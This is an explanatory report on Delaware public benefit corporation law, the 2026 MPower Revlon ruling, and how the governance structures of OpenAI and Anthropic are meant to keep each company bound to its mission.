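For an AI company, the objective might be to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. The standard could be a maximum score on a test that outside scientists run. The report would then list the scores and assess whether the company had met its objective. The company could instead choose to train 10,000 teachers to use chatbots, report that it had trained 11,000, and not mention its most dangerous models in the report. Either report could satisfy the statute if the charter's public benefit were broad enough.

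### What the statute leaves out

The statute doesn't rank the three interests, so it doesn't require directors to put the mission first when it conflicts with profit. It also sets no minimum share of profit or staff time for the mission, and it doesn't require directors to explain how they weighed the interests in a particular decision. A company's charter can set stricter rules, as OpenAI's does for safety decisions.

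Delaware also lets the directors choose the standard for measuring the company's performance, assess the company against it themselves and report the result to the stockholders who elected them. The company's charter or bylaws may require it to use an outside standard or get a certificate from an independent body, but the statute doesn't require either.

The report does not have to be public, either. A publicly traded company would find it hard to keep a report secret once thousands of stockholders had it, but a private company may have only a few dozen investors, so the people who could be hurt if it failed in its mission might never see the report. A company could require publication by adding one sentence to its bylaws, so the public can reasonably ask why an AI company has chosen to keep its report private.

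### The first court ruling: Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

For 13 years after Delaware created the PBC, Delaware courts gave almost no guidance on what a PBC's directors owe anyone when the company is sold. The first written decision on the subject, issued on July 29, 2026, concerned a student lender.

MPower Financing lends money to international students to study in the United States. In October 2024 it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the attempt failed. MPower's agreements with its lenders required it to have at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it urgently needed money to comply.

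Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock. Tilden Park had also chosen two of the nine directors, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026). On January 20 the funds offered MPower $15 million. On January 30, the day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and asked for the right to turn their existing debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price that later rose to $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50.

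The low price would greatly dilute the other stockholders' holdings. The $109 million of debt would convert into about 48 million shares at $2.25 each, compared with about 7 million at $15.50. At the lower price, the funds' stake would rise from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, while everyone else's would fall from 74.5 percent to about 15. A stockholder who had owned 10 percent of MPower would end up with about 2 percent.

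The board approved the outline of the deal on January 31, with Tilden Park's two directors not voting, but it kept the right to look for a better one. In February it appointed a special committee of three independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for the same amount of money with much less dilution. On March 6 it opened the company's records to other possible investors, who had until March 15 to make an offer.

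The stockholders who later sued alleged that the adviser had done a poor job. They said it had not approached obvious candidates such as the student lender Sallie Mae and had rejected an offer from existing stockholders to raise $20 million. Their complaint gave no terms for that offer, so Cook could not tell whether it was better.

MPower's lawyer recommended that stockholders vote on the deal, and its chief executive agreed. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. The final loan was for $28.125 million. The funds also got the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new shares, new debt and the hiring or firing of managers. When Cook ruled 16 months later, the record didn't show whether the funds had converted their debt.

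Stockholders who together held nearly 30 percent of MPower sued the three committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the funds for aiding the breach. Both sides accepted that the deal was a change of control and that *Revlon* would have applied to an ordinary company.

Earlier Delaware decisions had been unclear about whether *Revlon* was a standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, or a standard of review, which is how a court checks whether they did it. Cook distinguished the two and decided that *Revlon* can't apply to a PBC as a standard of conduct, because a director cannot both balance three interests and pursue only the highest price.

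A form of enhanced scrutiny might still apply as a standard of review. Cook suggested the name "PBC enhanced scrutiny" for a test of whether directors had balanced the three interests within the range of reasonableness. He reasoned that a sale of control still has enormous consequences even if the company has a public purpose. But he did not decide whether the test applies, because the safe harbour in section 365(b) was enough to dismiss the case.

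The stockholders lost because they did not allege facts suggesting that the committee fell outside the safe harbour. They conceded that its members were independent and admitted having no evidence of gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness. They never argued that the deal was waste, and MPower had plainly received money it needed.

The remaining question was whether the committee was informed. Cook didn't decide how strict this test should be, because the complaint failed even under the stricter version. The stockholders had challenged only the search for a better price, which concerned their own financial interests. They had alleged nothing about whether the committee had informed itself about the students or the company's mission. In a later brief, they argued that no balancing had taken place, but Cook held that they had raised this too late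 and had no specific facts to support it.

The claim against the funds also failed because section 365(b) treats protected directors as having satisfied their duties, which left no breach for the funds to aid. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) notes that other Delaware protections only shield directors from particular remedies and may leave the other party to a deal open to claims. Lenders and buyers therefore have their own reason to want a PBC's board to qualify for the safe harbour.

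### How much the ruling settles

Morrison Foerster points out a strange implication of how Cook treats the word "informed". If stockholders must allege that directors failed to inform themselves about any of the three interests, a director might defeat the claim by showing that he had looked into just one. A board could study the price for months, ignore the mission completely and still count as informed. This would make the balancing duty almost meaningless, and it is hard to believe that Cook intended it. The complaint before him didn't discuss balancing at all, and a future judge could easily read him as requiring the board to inform itself about each interest.

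Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) advises boards to write down how they considered all three interests. MPower's committee won because the stockholders never properly alleged a failure to balance, but the record did not prove that the committee had balanced anything. A stockholder who demands the company's internal records before suing, which these stockholders did not do, may find that a board has no evidence of balancing.

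The lawyers also disagree about how much of the decision is binding. Gibson Dunn and Cooley describe the conclusion about *Revlon* as a holding. Morrison Foerster thinks it does not bind future courts, because Cook did not rely on it to dismiss the case. Morrison Foerster seems to be right, since the safe harbour would have ended the case whatever Cook thought of *Revlon*. Still, Cook's reading follows so directly from the words of section 365(a) that another judge would need a good reason to depart from it.

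The Delaware Supreme Court has not yet ruled on Cook's view. Gibson Dunn noted two days after the decision that the court might review it. A losing party in Delaware normally has 30 days from the final order to appeal, and there seems to have been no public report of an appeal by early October 2026.

Gibson Dunn observes that Cook did not consider whether the two funds were controlling stockholders with duties of their own. A stockholder that controls a PBC and uses that power to enrich itself could still face a lawsuit, even if the directors who approved the deal were fully protected.

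### A high bid from the wrong buyer

Suppose an AI company has 1 billion shares that trade at $50 each. Buyer A offers $70 a share in cash, but the board believes A would release the company's models without proper safety tests. Buyer B offers $60 a share in cash and will sign a contract to keep the tests. Choosing B would cost the stockholders $10 a share, or $10 billion in total.

| The board's choice | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
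|---|---|---|
| Sell to A for $70 billion | Allowed, and the obvious choice once the board has decided to sell | Allowed if the board considered all three interests |
| Sell to B for $60 billion | Probably a breach, unless A might be unable to complete the purchase | Allowed if the directors are informed and disinterested |
| Refuse both and stay independent | Allowed if the board reasonably thinks this is better for stockholders in the long run | Allowed, and the board can give the mission as its reason |

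An ordinary corporation's board doesn't have to sell just because someone offers a high price. *Revlon* generally applies once the board decides to sell control. The two legal forms therefore differ most in the middle row, where the board has decided to sell and prefers a safer buyer who offers less.

Before choosing B, the PBC's directors should find out what A really plans to do with the models, how firmly the contract would bind B, and what each sale would mean for staff and users. They should also acknowledge that choosing B would cost $10 billion, and record why they think the safety commitments are worth it. If B had promised the chief executive a well-paid job, he should stay out of the decision, because section 365(b) protects only disinterested directors.

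The directors might still get into trouble over the price they accepted from B. Cook cites a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and others, which suggested that a court might defer to how a PBC board divides value between stockholders and the public, but check more strictly whether the board obtained as much total value as it reasonably could. If B would have paid $65 billion for the company on the same terms, the directors gave up $5 billion without gaining anything for the mission. A court that adopted this test, called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might well find that unreasonable. Section 365(b) could still protect the directors if their decision was "informed", so it matters how strictly courts interpret that word.

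The same board could choose A instead. It might reason that its fears about A are uncertain, that a premium of $20 billion over the market price is very large, and that A's money would pay for useful research. A stockholder who cared about the mission could sue, but would face the same safe harbour as the MPower stockholders. Some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill" because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it may permit or even require directors to turn down a high bid from a buyer who won't support the mission. The claim that directors may refuse such a bid is well supported, but a duty to refuse is doubtful in practice, because directors who accept the bid after studying all three interests are just as safe as directors who reject it.

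The stockholders would also have to approve a merger with B, and they might vote it down in the hope of getting A's $70. They could elect new directors who favour A. Buyer A could also offer to buy their shares directly, and the board would then have to decide whether to use a poison pill to block the offer. No Delaware court has ruled on whether a PBC may use a poison pill to defend its mission. A PBC would have a much better argument than craigslist had, since its charter commits it to the mission. PBC status protects directors from liability for choosing the mission, but stockholders who want the money can still replace them in the end.

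### Does PBC status bind a company to its mission?

Critics object that the public benefit corporation form allows a company to have a mission but doesn't compel it to pursue one, and they have a strong case on the text of the statute. The board picks a broad purpose, decides how much weight to give it, measures its own progress and reports only to stockholders. If it puts profit first every time, it can say that it balanced the interests and found that profit outweighed the others. The people the mission is supposed to help have no claim against the directors. An ordinary corporation can already justify most good works as sound long-term business, so an outsider could watch the two kinds of company for years without seeing any difference.

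MPower's case supports the critics in one respect. The first directors whom section 365(b) protected in a sale of control had approved a deal that gave control to two lenders, even though holders of most of the stock objected. They had not turned down money for the sake of a mission, and they never had to show that the deal was good for students. It may well have been, because MPower might have had to stop lending if it broke its debt agreements.

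The form's defenders reply that its main value is freeing directors from the duty to maximise the sale price. Strine counted this among the most important consequences of the statute. A founder who believes his technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands has good reason to want a board that can lawfully refuse the highest bidder. The board might face this decision only once, but it determines who controls the company afterwards. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many boards in takeovers, concluded that the statute substantially protects the directors of mission-driven companies, but warned that the form is "not a free pass".

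This reply seems right about sales of control and somewhat persuasive in other situations. Directors of an ordinary corporation who care about safety have to present every precaution as good for long-run profit, even when it isn't. A PBC's directors can honestly approve a precaution that will certainly cost stockholders money and benefit only strangers, and they can defend it to investors who bought shares with clear notice of the mission.

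However, an ordinary corporation may be able to get part of a PBC's advantage without becoming a PBC. Greco and Guarnera explain that Delaware amended another safe harbour, section 144, in 2025, and that it may now protect directors of any corporation in a sale of control if independent directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs* adds that a corporation may be able to modify its directors' *Revlon* duties in its charter, though the limits are unclear.

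The PBC would still have an advantage when directors deliberately accept less money. If a director of an ordinary corporation knows he must seek the best price but sells for $10 billion less to protect the public, he may struggle to prove that he acted in good faith. A PBC's director has no duty to seek the best price. This is a good reason for an AI company to choose the PBC form if it expects to turn down money for safety one day, but it gives others little reason to assume that the company will do so.

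Most published commentary on the MPower ruling comes from law firms that advise boards, so it concentrates on how directors can avoid liability. For someone deciding whether to trust an AI company, who chooses the directors matters more, because the statute leaves directors nearly as free to neglect the company's mission as to follow it.

### How a company can give up PBC status

When Delaware created the PBC, it made conversion between a PBC and an ordinary corporation difficult. Gibson Dunn explains that a supermajority of stockholders had to approve a change in either direction. Dissenting stockholders of an ordinary corporation that became a PBC also had a special appraisal right, which let them demand the fair value of their shares in cash.

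Delaware removed both requirements in 2020, which made the form more attractive to companies that had been unsure about it. Boards no longer had to worry that dissenters would demand a large cash payment, and investors knew they could reverse a conversion if it went badly. But the amendments also removed a safeguard that had helped keep existing PBCs committed to their missions.

The PBC part of the Delaware Code no longer requires a special vote to give up PBC status. Under section 361, the general rules for corporations apply where the PBC part has no rule of its own, so a PBC can normally drop the status by amending its charter. The board proposes the amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. The board and stockholders could also keep the status and change the stated public benefit, perhaps replacing a promise to develop AI safely with a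 promise to make it widely available.

The directors are still PBC directors when they propose the change, so they presumably have to balance all three interests first. This duty is unlikely to stop them. An informed and disinterested board could conclude that the company needs new investors, that those investors dislike the PBC form, and that a bankrupt company can't serve its mission. The safe harbour would then protect that decision like any other.

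A company that wants to stay a PBC can use its own charter to restore protection against a change of status. If the charter requires two-thirds of the votes to drop PBC status, holders of just over one-third can block the change. Delaware law then requires the same two-thirds vote to remove that clause. A charter can also give holders of a special class of stock a veto over dropping the company's mission.

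Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, started as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and reportedly gave up that status in 2024. Delaware's 2020 amendments did not affect xAI, because a corporation's home state governs its legal form. But the case illustrates the same weakness, since members of the public who were reassured by xAI's status had no vote on whether the company kept it.

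## How does the OpenAI Foundation control OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can remove any of them. A committee of the foundation's board can also stop the company from releasing a model. The power over directors comes from a special class of stock, so it doesn't depend on how much of the company the foundation owns. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to use these powers against themselves.

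### How the plan to end nonprofit control changed

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a PBC would run and control its business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review on October 9 in response to earlier news of the plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit's board had made this decision. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting"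 by the two attorneys general, and both accounts could be true.

Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose signatories included a former OpenAI employee and Professor Dorff of UCLA, warned the attorneys general that month that voting control would not be enough. PBC directors owe the same balancing duty whether the nonprofit or investors elect them. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements might decide that their duty required them to put profit first too.

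The campaigners overstated this point. Section 365(b) protects an informed, disinterested director who gives the mission a great deal of weight, so the nonprofit could look for directors who would do that. But the campaigners were right that the law would not require directors to do so. They asked OpenAI to state in the PBC's charter that the mission comes before every other interest. OpenAI eventually did this, but only for safety and security decisions.

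OpenAI signed a memorandum with California Attorney General Rob Bonta on October 27, 2025, and completed the restructuring the next day, when Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said in a statement that she did not object. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan."

### Who owns the company

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the foundation held a 26 percent stake, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47 percent.

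The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian summary of a Financial Times report. The current percentage does not seem to be public. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September, up from about $130 billion at closing. Each new round dilutes the stake further, but not by much when the valuation is high. If a company worth $1.25 trillion sells $20 billion of new shares, a 25 percent stake shrinks to about 24.6 percent.

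The foundation also holds a **warrant**, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth more than $5 trillion, up from $500 billion at closing. The further the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more equity the foundation gets. For example, if the set price is $1,000 and the shares trade at $1,250, the right to buy one share is worth $250, or a fifth of a share. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

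Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objects that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution. This worry is reasonable but easy to exaggerate, because the warrant pays according to the share price in 2040, not how quickly the price rises, and a serious accident before then could make it worthless. Still, the foundation judges whether a model is safe to release, and it would gain a great deal from the company's growth.

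### Who appoints and removes the directors

The foundation's power over OpenAI Group's board comes from Class N common stock, which only the foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the foundation holds this stock. It can also remove them, at any time according to OpenAI.

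The other stockholders have less power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's charter lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. With nine directors, that is three a year. The foundation chooses the replacements, so investors could remove a director they found too cautious but couldn't choose the successor.

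Such a vote would have been hard to win with the stakes at closing. If every ordinary share carried one vote and the foundation voted against removal, the other stockholders would have had 74 percent of the votes and needed 66.7 percent. They would have had to cast nine-tenths of their votes for removal. Microsoft alone could have blocked removal by siding with the foundation.

### What the company can't do without the foundation's approval

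As long as it holds Class N stock, the foundation must approve these actions in writing before OpenAI Group takes them:

- changing the company's corporate governance guidelines
- changing the mission in the company's charter
- selling control of the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock
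- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock

These rights block most of the obvious ways around the foundation's control. For example, OpenAI Group can't dilute the Class N vote by issuing more Class N stock, or merge into a new company whose charter leaves out that class.

The list does not cover prices, new products, executive pay or the sale of ordinary shares that can't elect directors. The foundation influences these matters mainly through its power to choose and dismiss the company's board. The foundation can also give up its rights. Under the memorandum, the foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N stock.

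### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

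Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings and gets the information its directors get. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who wasn't also a director of OpenAI Group, so everyone else on the committee necessarily sat on both boards.

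The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, though there is no public account of which models it delayed or for how long.

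It is less clear whether the committee could catch a problem that the company missed or didn't report. The company must give the foundation the staff, technology and research it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what that includes. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Part-time directors can't inspect the work of thousands of employees by themselves, but the foundation could solve this by using its right to staff and other support from the company.

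### What notice the attorneys general receive

The foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

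The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts. Bonta can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense. The foundation must also tell him in advance about any material change to the safety committee's authority, and Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

None of this gives either attorney general a veto. An attorney general who objected would have to go to court or persuade the foundation to drop the proposal. The notice clause also doesn't mention the foundation surrendering its Class N stock, although that would very likely count as a change of control.

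### When directors must ignore stockholders' profits

On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC. On "safety and security issues", the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI uses to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law allows this restriction on directors because it lets a company's charter change how the board manages the business.

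Suppose testers find that a new OpenAI model sometimes helps users break into hospital computers. Fixing this would take three months, but releasing the model now would bring in $1 billion a month.

1. At an ordinary PBC, the directors could weigh the $3 billion against the risk to hospitals. The safe harbour would protect an informed and disinterested board whether it released the model or waited.
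2. OpenAI Group's directors must leave the stockholders' $3 billion out. They may ask only whether releasing the model now or waiting serves the mission better.
3. If they conclude that waiting is better, they have to wait, even if it costs $30 billion.
4. If they decide to release the model, the Safety and Security Committee can still halt it.

The rule excludes profit for stockholders as a reason to release a model, but it is weaker than it looks. Directors can turn many commercial arguments into arguments about the mission, so a board that wants to release a model can usually find a permitted reason. Directors could reason, perhaps sincerely, that the $3 billion would pay for safety research, or that a less careful competitor will take the lead if OpenAI waits.

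OpenAI plans to show advertising to more ChatGPT users, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Suppose this would bring in another $5 billion a year but make the free version less pleasant to use. The directors must consider the stockholders' financial interests, the users' interests, and the mission, which a widely available free service arguably advances. They can approve the plan for the revenue, and the safe harbour would protect them. The foundation couldn't veto the plan, though it could replace the directors who approved it.

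It is much harder to say which duty applies if the advertisements are for teenagers, or if the chatbot chooses them based on conversations about mental illness. The charter's rule expressly covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security" further. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, and in 2026 it asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

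Budgets may be the most important case. If the company moves a tenth of its computing power from monitoring its models to serving paying customers, it can call this a business decision even though the models become less safe. Managers will often be the first to judge whether a decision concerns safety or business, and the committee can't review decisions it isn't told about.

On a sensible reading, the directors would make such a decision in two steps. They would consider only the mission when deciding how much monitoring the models need, then balance all three interests when dividing up the remaining computing power. The words "in respect of safety and security issues" seem broad enough to allow this, but no court appears to have interpreted them.

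Section 365(b) might not protect directors who make a safety decision, because it covers decisions that balance competing interests and OpenAI's charter forbids such balancing on safety. The business judgment rule would probably protect them anyway if they acted carefully and in good faith. A director who secretly considered profits when making a safety decision would break the charter, but this would be very difficult to prove if the minutes recorded only mission-related reasons.

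### Nine people on both boards

The foundation had eight directors in June 2026. It added two bank and finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, in July, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9. Nine of the eleven directors, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, are also directors of OpenAI Group. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano.

Christiano was appointed seven weeks before Delaware's deadline, which gave the foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. California's memorandum is worded slightly differently and requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, so a very literal reader could argue that one of the existing directors should have left the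 company's board. Even the company's critics don't press this point, and a newcomer may well be more independent than a director who has just left the company's board.

The appointment adds to the foundation's expertise but has little effect on votes. If all eleven directors vote, a majority is six. To remove a director of OpenAI Group, Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes, all of them from that director's colleagues on the company's board. Four of the nine directors who sit on both boards would have to give up their company seats before directors without one had a majority on a board of eleven.

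OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and makes sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap can keep the foundation better informed, because a director who sits on the company's board learns what its executives are planning, while a separate charity board might hear about a dangerous model only after its release. But Kolter already gets this information as an observer, without a vote or a duty to the company's stockholders, and OpenAI planned the same role for the second foundation-only director. The foundation could therefore have well-informed directors without seating nearly all of them on both boards.

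The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It points to directors' business interests as well as the overlap:

- Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.
- Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that is an OpenAI partner.
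- Another director, Adam D'Angelo, owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes make it harder to rely on the directors' independence, though they don't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal from any of these companies. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent but lets the board decide who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the company can formally meet the rule even though Vélez and Vince run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

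The nonprofit has exercised some control over the business. Its board dismissed Altman in 2023, although the dismissal did not last, and Kolter's committee has delayed models. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen therefore overstated the case in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

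Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's special stock protects them from OpenAI's investors instead of protecting the public. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help it fend off a takeover bid by Musk. Founders often use such stock to keep their positions. Class N stock would work the same way whether the board cared about the mission or wanted to keep its seats, so one can't tell from the law which kind of board OpenAI has.

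Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial supports the critics. When he was asked whether the foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he answered that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Under the attorneys general's terms, the foundation is supposed to oversee the PBC's safety work as well as make grants.

### How the new structure compares with the old one

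Not For Private Gain compares the new arrangement with the capped-profit structure that OpenAI used from 2019 and with the plan that OpenAI abandoned.

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority stockholder's votes | Appoints and removes directors; can halt models |
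| Majority of independent directors | Yes | No requirement | Required |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the foundation's safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

The campaigners consider the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. The foundation has lost its general power to manage the business and its claim on the enormous profits that AGI might bring. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also no longer exclude AGI. That exclusion had left the nonprofit free to decide not to sell AGI at all.

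The foundation's legal powers are narrower than before, but some of them may be easier to use. In 2023 the nonprofit's board had full legal authority over the business and still could not keep Altman from returning. Delaying one model by a few weeks provokes much less resistance than removing a chief executive, and the committee has apparently done this without meeting any. The regular meetings with the attorneys general are also new.

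The attorneys general also secured a commitment to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise is not legally binding, because OpenAI left it out of the PBC's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has not explained how it would carry out the promise.

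### Why the foundation could sell its shares and keep the board

The foundation's ordinary shares give it a claim on the company's value, and its Class N stock gives it the power to appoint directors. It could sell all its ordinary shares and keep the Class N stock. It would then have no share of future profits apart from the warrant, but it could still appoint all nine directors, and its committee could still halt a model.

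A sale would weaken the foundation in one respect, by leaving it fewer votes to protect a director whom the other stockholders wanted to remove. The table again assumes that each ordinary share carries one vote.

| Foundation's ordinary shares | Proportion of the other shares needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 13% | 77% |
| None | 67% |

Even in the bottom row, stockholders could remove only three of the nine directors in a year, and the foundation would replace them.

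Someone who buys OpenAI shares on the stock market owns part of the profits but has no vote on who joins the board. No one could take over the company without the foundation's consent, however much they offered the stockholders. When a safety decision would hurt the share price, the directors would have to disregard that loss.

Investors have bought shares with few or no votes at Facebook and Google, but the founders of those companies owned a lot of stock and lost money when the price fell. A foundation that kept control after selling its shares would lose little by halting a profitable model. It would therefore be better at protecting the mission but less predictable for investors, who might pay less for the shares. The foundation currently has a large financial stake in OpenAI, which OpenAI presents as an advantage because it ties the foundation's resources to the company's growth.

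### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents, called an S-1, to the federal securities regulator in June 2026. It had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It originally hoped to list that year, but by December 1 it had moved the date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had also cut the target for its ongoing private funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected.

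California's memorandum has no provision ending the foundation's Class N rights when OpenAI lists its shares. OpenAI can go public without creating a new class of voting stock by selling ordinary shares that don't elect directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's rights, including the safety committee's contract, will continue after the listing. The public will be able to check this in OpenAI's S-1, which the company must publish at least 15 days before it begins formal meetings to present the shares to investors.

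The greater risk is that the foundation agrees to give up some of its power. Exame reports that OpenAI's operating loss in its most recent quarter was about $13.5 billion, so it badly needs investors' money. Large investors could ask for the right to elect a few directors, as they asked earlier for changes to the capped-profit structure. The foundation's board would have to decide whether this served the mission, and nine of the eleven people voting would also be directors of the company that needed the money.

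## How does Anthropic protect its mission without a charity in control?

Anthropic splits control of its board between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors through one share of Class T stock. Seven co-founders jointly hold one share of Class F stock, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other stockholder matters. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its public investors can't outvote the trust or the founders. But the founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trust, so the trust protects the mission from investors better than from the people who run the company.

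Anthropic is a Delaware PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Its directors must balance that benefit against other interests, but they seem to have no equivalent of OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore profit on safety issues. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* reports that Anthropic warned investors only that its board may not resolve conflicts in their favour. How far the company follows its mission therefore depends heavily on who its directors are.

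### Five classes of stock

The company sets out its share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on November 2.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
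| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class N shares keep its largest business partners from voting. They are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares, which elect OpenAI's board. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's filing in his newsletter, thezvi, lists Google and Amazon among the holders. Each has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

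New votes of this kind don't reduce the founders' voting power. Sales of new stock don't either, because the number of Class F votes rises to keep the class at 50.1 percent of the total. For example, if investors hold 7.5 billion Class A shares, Class F carries about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, Class F rises to about 8.53 billion votes.

### Who elects and removes each director

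Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, which means its trustees hold property for a stated purpose instead of for named people. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent, to have no financial interest in the company, and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the intended number of trustees at five. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

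The trustees don't run the business. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive; they can only choose directors who might do so.

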